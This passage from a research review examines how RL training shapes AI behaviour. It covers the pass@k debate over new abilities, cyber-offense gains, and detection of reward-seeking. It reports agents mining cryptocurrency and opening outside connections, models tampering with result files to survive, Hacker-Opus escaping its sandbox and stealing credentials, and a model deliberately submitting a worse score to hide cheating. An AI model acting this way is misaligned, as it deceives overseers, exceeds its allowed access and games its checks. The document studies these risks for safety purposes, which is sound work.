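*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team first noticed a problem when firewall alerts arrived early one morning. The team's training servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the timing of the alerts with the RL records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running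 code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. In the most serious cases, it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mining.

No prompt asked for these acts, and the tasks did not require them. The developers call them "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools under RL. "Instrumental" suggests that the agent wanted money or computing power in order to achieve some other goal, which the account does not establish. The developers describe the logs but do not reproduce them, give no rates, and do not say whether these rollouts earned reward.

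That last omission matters most here. If mining did nothing for the task, the reward did not directly favour it, although training can strengthen a useless action that happens to occur in a successful rollout. The agent may also have been imitating something from its pretraining data, in which case RL gave it the opportunity to mine but did not teach it to. ROME is good evidence that an agent can do serious and unexpected things during training, but weak evidence that training taught it to do them.

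### Harmful acts under controlled conditions

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied harmful acts that are not needed to earn the reward. They trained models on ordinary coding problems, ran the code that each model wrote and rewarded it for passing tests. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the problem. They might tell the model that its accuracy is stored in a certain file and that a poor result will get it abandoned, or they might describe a developer whose career depends on the result. They then checked whether the model's code also did anything harmful, such as altering the file, deleting another model, using up memory or sending data to an outside server.

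They defined five levels of risk, according to how much the model does on its own initiative:

1. The prompt tells the model to do something harmful.
2. The prompt hints at it.
3. The prompt gives only background information.
4. The model finds the background information in its environment.
5. The model knows the background from pretraining, and nothing in the current task supplies it.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 108 prompts, 36 for each of the first three levels, and trained eight models separately on each prompt. The scores for five of the models, in percent, were:

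| Model | Level 1: told | Level 2: hinted | Level 3: background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 48.3 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Llama's 74.4 percent is the share of prompts for which the model committed at least one harmful act during a run of up to 20 training steps. At 32 rollouts a step, a full run would give it 640 chances to do so. A model that did something harmful in only one rollout in 470 would therefore score about 74 percent, assuming the rate was the same for every prompt. The true rate may be much higher, but it can't be determined from this score. Because of the cost, the reasoning models had only one run per prompt, so small differences between their scores mean little.

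Two of the reasoning models scored very low at level 3, apparently because they focused on the coding problem and ignored the system prompt. Their scores were much higher at level 4, where they had to search a folder for the problem and found the background information in a file beside it. With the same background-only prompts, Qwen3-4B rose from 3.3 to 84.2 percent and Qwen3-8B from 5.8 to 69.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily influenced by what they find in their environment. However, some of the increase probably comes from the instructions, which told the models to consider all the information they found. The file was also named as an important message.

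For level 5, the researchers put the background information in a simulated pretraining stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 documents, some of which described an invented company and its AI model. During RL, the system prompt gave only the two invented names. When the documents about the company made up 10 percent of the mix, the model did not commit harmful acts. When they were written like news articles and made up 30 percent or more, it began committing them, and its score reached 100 percent in three of the four scenarios. So knowledge from an earlier stage of training can shape what a model does during RL. But the researchers had based the documents on level 1 prompts, which tell the model what to do, and no ordinary pretraining set would devote 30 percent of its text to one fictional company. Zhang and colleagues accept that the risk may be rare at present.

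They also trained three copies of Llama at once and told them that only the most accurate would survive. All three tampered with the recorded results, and the copy that started in the lead tampered least. Training models beforehand to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the scores of two Qwen models considerably but made little difference to Llama's.

None of this shows that RL taught the models to cause harm, because they might have responded to the same prompts in the same way before training. In a more direct test, the researchers gave Llama a prompt that told it to leak data and tracked the share of harmful rollouts over 60 steps. When the model earned reward only for passing the coding tests, that share fell quickly and settled at a low level above zero. Llama tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so those rollouts failed the tests. A more capable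 model might write both, and then the tests would no longer discourage the harm.

The share rose when the researchers added a second reward for following instructions, including those in the system prompt. A judge model gave ten points to code that carried out the harmful instruction and attempted the problem, and four to code that solved the problem but ignored that instruction, so the rise was to be expected.

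## Does exploration create dangerous abilities or bring out ones already there?

Exploration during RL may bring out dangerous abilities a model already has rather than create new ones. For example, a model that is good at breaking into networks after RL may already have been able to do it, rarely and unreliably, when pretraining ended. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL creates new abilities, mostly using mathematics and coding problems because a program can check the answers.

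### Pass@k

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent. If it succeeds on 0.1 percent, its pass@256 is about 23 percent.

Testers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw n attempts, count the c successes and work out what share of the sets of k attempts that can be chosen from the n contain at least one success. That share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in four attempts, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent.

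Researchers then compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model before RL. The trained model should stay ahead even when k is large if RL taught it to solve new problems. If RL only made existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up and may even overtake it. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 1 percent of attempts, and RL raises that rate to 90 percent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half. Pass@1 rises from 1 to 45 percent, while pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 percent.

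Failing k attempts does not prove that a model lacks an ability, however large k is, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. "Already there" therefore has to mean that the model can succeed within some realistic number of attempts.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison mainly on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using six sets of mathematics problems, three of coding problems and two of problems with images. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts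 per problem. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A base model that gets the right answer on its 200th attempt may have guessed, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, a much harder competition, it did so for five of six. The base models also caught up on coding tasks, where guessing hardly works because the answer must pass every test.

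Wider exploration did little to change the result. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 and sampling the trained model at a higher temperature each improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

Later tests have mostly supported this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and solved them 23.5 percent of the time on a single attempt, so they were never far beyond its ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL improved Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt and by about 4.8 points with four to sixteen, but that the base model solved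 more problems than the RL-trained model when each had 64 attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL models with their starting models. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens before answering scores zero, however good its work was, so Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing in time, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, the third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five held up as real gains, which is surprisingly few given that eight failures is a low bar for calling a problem unsolved.

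### Longer runs and different starting points

One reply is that ordinary RL runs are too short. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a 2025 project called ProRL presented evidence that prolonged RL can uncover behaviour that the base model does not show even when sampled extensively.

Yang included a later version, ProRL v2, among the 20 models. On physics, its entire gain at its training limit of 8,000 tokens came from finishing in time. That conclusion depends partly on problems that the starting model never solved but also did not always finish. Yang attributes gains on these problems to finishing. If they counted as unsolved, ProRL v2 would have extended its starting model's reach by 6.7 points, much more than 2.1. Yang leaves them out because starting models close most of the gap in finishing when they get more tokens. This argument is fair,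 but it does not rule out a modest real extension, and Yang tested only physics and mathematics.

The stage at which RL starts may matter as much as the length of the run. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL after fine-tuning on worked solutions mainly made existing successes more frequent. Yang's 20 models all began as reasoning models that had been fine-tuned this way, so their results may understate what RL can do from an earlier stage. But Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics tests, and still found that the base models caught up with the RL-trained ones, sometimes only after hundreds of attempts, which a test that stops at 32 could miss.

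### Combining known skills

A stronger reply is that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) recounts an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions, f and g, but never saw them combined as f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine them, and the new skill carried over to other settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar result for programs that simulate moving objects. Before RL, the model almost never wrote a correct program for combinations it had not practised, such as a moving box with gravity. After RL, it passed 60 to 70 percent of them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, also solved problems with more numbers and unfamiliar structures.

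In *OMEGA* (2025), however, RL made models good at separate mathematical skills, often with accuracy above 69 percent, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills at once. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests an explanation for this difference between code and mathematics. A programmer can often merge two pieces of code largely as they are, while a mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning. If so, attacks on software may be among the easier things for RL to assemble, because they are also code.

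*Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended a model's skill from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only when the model had already seen some examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each sub-problem separately.

Qu's own experiment helps explain why results differ. The task was to apply a sequence of two to four operations to a five-digit string. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught small models one or both operations, gave some of them examples of the two combined, and then ran the same RL on each. The results on 150 new problems, in percent, included:

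| Model and earlier training | Pass@1, before → after RL | Pass@64, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B, F and G separately | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

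Gemma and Qwen3 could both carry out F and G perfectly, and neither had solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Yet RL worked on Gemma and did nothing for Qwen3. Qu went back to the training problems and found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. Gemma may have had as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, and RL raised its success rate to nearly one in two.

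Gemma's result shows that tests for dangerous abilities can miss one that later training brings out. A tester who gave the model 64 attempts at each of the 150 problems would have recorded no successes shortly before RL made them common. Testing the component skills separately can also miss an ability. Some of Qu's models learned to use G inside complete solutions but failed almost every time when asked to perform G alone.

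### Where the dispute stands

Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can already do when RL begins. If the model already succeeds fairly often, RL makes it more reliable. If it has the component skills but very rarely combines them correctly, RL can produce an ability that is new for practical purposes. If it lacks a component skill, RL can do little. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports this last point. When the researchers left eight basic skills, a third of the total, out of training, RL on the remaining skills did not recover them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found only small gains on tasks that required an operation the model had not practised.

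This account fits most of the results, but nearly all of them come from models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, working on problems with one checkable answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might extend abilities further if models interacted with an environment over many turns. Large developers now train agents this way. An agent can read an error message, look something up and try again, so a rollout can contain information that the base model never had. Outsiders cannot compare the strongest models with their pre-RL versions because they have no access to those versions.

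### Why reliability can be enough

Suppose a model can carry out an attack once in a thousand attempts, and RL raises that to nine in ten. With 5,000 attempts each, both models would almost certainly succeed at least once, so they would look alike on a pass@5000 test. They are very different in practice, because an attacker using the weaker model needs about a thousand attempts on average, pays for all of them, and risks alerting the target with every failure.

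The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy if a locked file opens, and then sampling the model many times can partly replace training. It is much harder if the model produces, say, a thousand different laboratory procedures and the only way to tell which one works is to try them. Pass@k counts a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out, so it overstates how much a weak model helps someone without expertise.

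Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and each must go right the first time. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time completes the task about once in 90,000 attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 72 percent. The model may have learned no new step, yet a tester would see it go from never completing the task to usually completing it. These figures are only illustrative, because real attacks allow retries and their steps differ in difficulty. Even so, if RL only makes models more reliable, that is little reassurance about an agent that works for hours.

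A developer can therefore accept all of Yue and colleagues' findings and still worry about which behaviours RL makes reliable. The findings also mean that a model not trained with RL on a dangerous ability may still have the basis for that ability, which anyone able to train the model further could develop. This is why some testers use RL to measure a model's worst-case ability.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

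Cyber skill is the best test case because it has recently grown fast and several organisations have measured the growth. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" rather than to explicit training.

According to Anthropic figures summarised by the news site Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to build a working attack on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The newer model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. In tests on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of the program in ten cases, while Opus 4.6 caused a single crash, which was less serious.

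The Firefox figures look like a gain in reliability. Two successes in several hundred attempts is a rate of around 1 percent or less, which gives a model a fair chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. The open-source results look more like an extension of what the model could do, though a single pass over many targets can't show whether a model never succeeds or does so very rarely. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RL, because Opus 4.6 is an earlier model, not Mythos Preview before RL.

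In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write that their main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and join these into a complete chain. This resembles the experiments on combining skills, where the evidence that RL creates new abilities is most convincing. The resemblance suggests that RL may have produced this skill too, but Cheng and colleagues do not trace it to RL. Epoch AI gathered about 15 cyber benchmarks to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated, and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks.

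### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to break into step by step. These tests are the longest independent record of the change during 2026. In the table, "newer Mythos Preview" is a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Test, 2026 | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
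| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview sometimes finished the whole attack and Opus 4.6 never did, which is roughly what one would expect if small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself at that point.

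The May results come from ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions of Mythos Preview shared the same pretraining, the improvement between them must come from later training, although ten runs of each version is a small sample.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all twelve runs. The jump from it to the newer models is large, but twelve straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22 percent, so they do not prove that the older model had no chance.

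According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At $50 an attempt, an attacker whose model succeeded once in a thousand runs would pay about $50,000 per success.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave the models a head start. The range therefore measures the models' ability, but its results are weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product. AISI had also reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so any single score should be treated with care. Other measurements are consistent with the range results, however. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, found that success on its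 easy challenges rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard ones from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

### Could a developer have left the skill out?

If cyber skill follows from general progress in coding and reasoning, training may have included no separate unsafe exploration that developers could have removed. Ordinary debugging involves finding a flaw in a program and understanding what the flaw allows. A developer who stopped a model from practising these skills would also make it worse at repairing software.

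Several facts support this view. The cyber gains came with broad ones, which Anthropic describes as "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many evaluations. Other developers soon reached similar levels. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4 percent on AISI's hardest set of separate security tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, too, sees such skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvement. In July, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It seems unlikely that all these developers relied on a special method for teaching models to hack.

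But the same accident may have happened at each developer. uberdavid's hypothesis, that models learned to break into systems by cheating on badly built coding tasks, predicts the same pattern, because such cheating would improve coding scores and hacking together wherever training environments were full of loopholes. The phrase "general improvements in code" doesn't specify which rollouts produced the improvements, and OpenAI's search of its own training found that reward had reinforced probing the system and hunting for hidden files. Models can also have security knowledge without explicit training, since pretraining text contains a great deal of it. If RL cannot supply missing basic skills, filtering out some of that text might reduce dangerous abilities more than narrowing exploration would.

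The by-product argument is convincing about most of the skill. A model that can understand a large program, form a plan and keep working for hours will be useful to an attacker even if it has never cheated on a test. How much practice at cheating adds is unknown. Developers could also use the experiment missing from OpenAI's account to find out. They would train one copy of a model with exploitable tasks and one without, then compare the copies' pass@k on cyber ranges. A gap at k = 1 that closed at large k would mean that cheating had made existing skill more reliable. A gap that remained at large k would be evidence that cheating had added something new.

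## Does learning to cheat on training tasks spread to other behaviour?

A coding model that learns to cheat by editing test files has gained a bad tendency, whether or not it has also become more capable. If the tendency is limited to test files, developers can fix the tasks and check for edits. The problem is much more serious if the same training makes the model more likely to break a promise, falsify a report or attack another company's computers. That depends on exactly what the model learned when it was rewarded for cheating.

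### A trick, a habit or an interest in the grader

Suppose a model gets through a hard coding task by telling the test program to skip the tests it would fail. It may have learned only a narrow trick, which is to skip tests when they are hard. It may have learned a general habit of exploiting, so that it looks for a loophole in any task that might have one. Or it may have become reward-seeking, so that it does whatever it believes its grader rewards, honest or not. On the original task, all three look the same. They should differ in other situations:

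| What the model learned | It meets a new task with an unfamiliar loophole | It comes to believe that the grader rewards admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trick | Misses the loophole | Still skips the tests |
| General habit of exploiting | Looks for the loophole and uses it | Still looks for loopholes |
| Reward-seeking | Uses the loophole if it expects a reward | Admits failure |

To find out whether a model has learned a general habit of cheating or only a particular trick, testers need loopholes that it has not practised on and a reliable way to detect when it uses them. Human inspectors and judge models both make mistakes, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable loopholes to a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks, which lets software record each use automatically.

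Reward-seeking is harder to detect because it often produces good behaviour. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that follows their intentions. Sometimes the difference is obvious. In one test, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But researchers can't count on such clear cases, or on the model writing down its reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests designed to expose reward-seeking in two versions of o3. The models mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent.

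### How the grader gap works

Højmark and Scheurer work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and carried out the study with OpenAI. Their method, published in July 2026, changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how far its behaviour follows. It goes like this:

1. The researchers pick a choice with no right answer. In the programming language Python, for example, one can build a list with a single-line "comprehension" or with a longer loop.
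2. They describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and some other party, such as users, prefers loops. They describe a second world with these preferences reversed.
3. A language model expands each description into roughly 9,200 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. Half concern the grader and half the other party.
4. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set of documents.
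5. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one writes comprehensions.

A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference between the two copies the grader gap:

Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is the feature counted, in this case comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader and D is the other party. The first term is the rate of f in the copy that learned that the grader prefers f and the other party prefers ¬f. The second is the rate of f in the copy that learned the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the other party has a negative gap.

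The researchers first tried teaching a model about one party at a time, which failed. They trained a test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions. Putting two parties in direct conflict prevents this kind of inference.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but capable models may recognise the statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote code in the users' style. The documents describe only what each party wants and leave out how AI models behave, because a model might copy any behaviour it read about. This precaution is sensible because *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments in which documents that merely discussed a model's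 tendency to cheat could raise or lower how often it cheated.

For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. A model that already writes comprehensions 98 percent of the time can increase that rate by almost nothing, so the difference in raw rates would understate how strongly its beliefs affect its behaviour.

### The rise during o3's training

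The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. All came from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, both directions of belief and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

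From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the gap grew in every pairing that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the others. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. They might still have learned the documents better, which would not have shown up in the pairing of users with EU law if they favoured neither. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations, and found none that accounted for the rise.

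The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved breaking a promise. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on multi-step programming exercises and on coding tasks combined with moral dilemmas. This is a limitation because developers increasingly train models to do multi-step work. The models may have recalled the documents less often on the tasks with weaker results, or focused less on the grader.

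Preferring one kind of list over another is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

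| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so reading that OpenAI's leadership regarded dishonesty as unacceptable made almost no difference when it also read that the grader wanted the task finished. The same documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

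The documents described situations much like the promise test, which probably made the beliefs easier to apply there than elsewhere. The results also come from a single training run of one model family. Still, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about what the grader would reward, much more than the early checkpoint's did.

OpenAI's o3 does not seem to have become reward-seeking by getting away with cheating. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments, even as the same run increased "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback and oversight outside the task's scenario. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the run included no training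 on tests of that kind. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred on tasks where the length of reasoning hardly changed. OpenAI also found no sign of the villainous persona that some models adopt after narrow training in bad behaviour.

If that is right, a developer could remove most exploits from its environments and still end up training a model to study its graders, because thinking about the grader helps even when the model doesn't cheat. A programmer who knows which features the examiner will test can focus on those without breaking any rules.

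### Models that had learned to cheat

Learning to cheat may still make reward-seeking worse. Redwood Research gave Højmark and colleagues two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood trained them by RL on coding tasks. The documents and style choices were unrelated to that exploit, so a model that had learned only the exploit should have responded to the documents as it did before the training.

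Instead, the grader gap rose sharply. On short Python problems, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi did, which is some reason to think the gap measures something real. The gap also rose on most of the other coding tasks, though Kimi's results on the promise task were an exception.

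An important weakness of this comparison is that each cheating model had a course of RL that its original did not, as well as having learned to cheat. Since o3's gap grew during RL with little successful cheating, some of the jump from 33 to 86 may come from the RL itself. Training a third copy for just as long on tasks with secure tests would show how much. The 33 points also matter because they come from the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released to the public.

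The researchers also tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that copy and to the original model's preference for the grader. They also needed many rounds of adjustment before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in an unfamiliar model might mean only that the model had not learned what the documents said.

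*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a more drastic experiment. Anthropic trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models with extensive RL in many real production environments that were open to reward hacking. The company regards the result, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, as a "plausible proxy" for what an ordinary run might produce if a developer had not worked hard to prevent and detect cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave a researcher advice on weapons and malicious software when asked.

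These behaviours support different conclusions. Stealing an answer key helps a model get a high score, so reward-seeking or a general habit of exploiting would explain it. Giving advice on weapons doesn't obviously earn a reward, which suggests a broader change of the sort researchers call emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. But a long course of RL might also weaken a model's refusals without any cheating, or the model might never have been thoroughly trained to refuse. The proper comparison is again a model with the same amount of training in environments where the exploits have been fixed.

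Hacker-Opus is closer to commercial practice than models that researchers train on a few hundred invented examples, because its environments and scale were realistic. But it represents a bad case, because Anthropic deliberately chose vulnerable environments, whereas an ordinary run mixes them with sound ones. Testing a single heavily exposed model also cannot show how much cheating a model can practise before its other behaviour changes.

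Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see one another's submissions. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When they moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

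Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected by the grader. An agent seeking only reward would have had no reason to do this, so imitation must explain part of the effect. The label still mattered, since nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted. Vaid's agents carried the behaviour over to a new problem because of what they had read, without any change to their parameters. The spread of cheating through a group of agents, as happened before the Hugging Face attack, therefore does not show that training instilled the habit in each one.

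### Awareness of grading in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for signs of reward-seeking in its own models and reports them in system cards, the long safety reports published with new models. Højmark and colleagues summarise several of these findings. Early in training, snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote out guesses about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words also found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

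Anthropic found internal patterns in Claude Fable 5 that distinguished easily exploited environments from others. This distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders both became sharper during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This indicates that the model had been using the representation to earn reward, which a correlation alone could not establish. But some of the lost reward could have come from honest work, since knowing what a grader checks can help a model understand what a task requires.

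Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that went through the Fable 5 card, reports hidden grader awareness in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, and actively exploitative awareness in about 6 percent. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance through hedging or a show of transparency, but not the code itself. These figures are not directly comparable with the 5 percent for Opus 4.8, which came from a different model and was not limited to high-risk tasks.

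A model can be aware that its work may be checked without seeking reward or changing its behaviour. But Claude Mythos Preview's system card describes a case in which this awareness did affect what the model did. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so a tester looking for implausibly good results would have missed the cheating.

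### Good behaviour can spread too

None of this means that RL inevitably makes models worse. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to produce the opposite effect. They wrote realistic conversations that test honesty, openness to correction, concern for human welfare and similar traits, and mixed a small amount of them into otherwise standard RL. They compared the resulting model with one that started from the same point and had the same amount of RL without these conversations.

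The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, harmful advice and reward hacking. One of the evaluations came from *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025). Training on health conversations alone made the model less prone to reward hacking and deception elsewhere. The model's answers about health also improved when the training included no health or science conversations.

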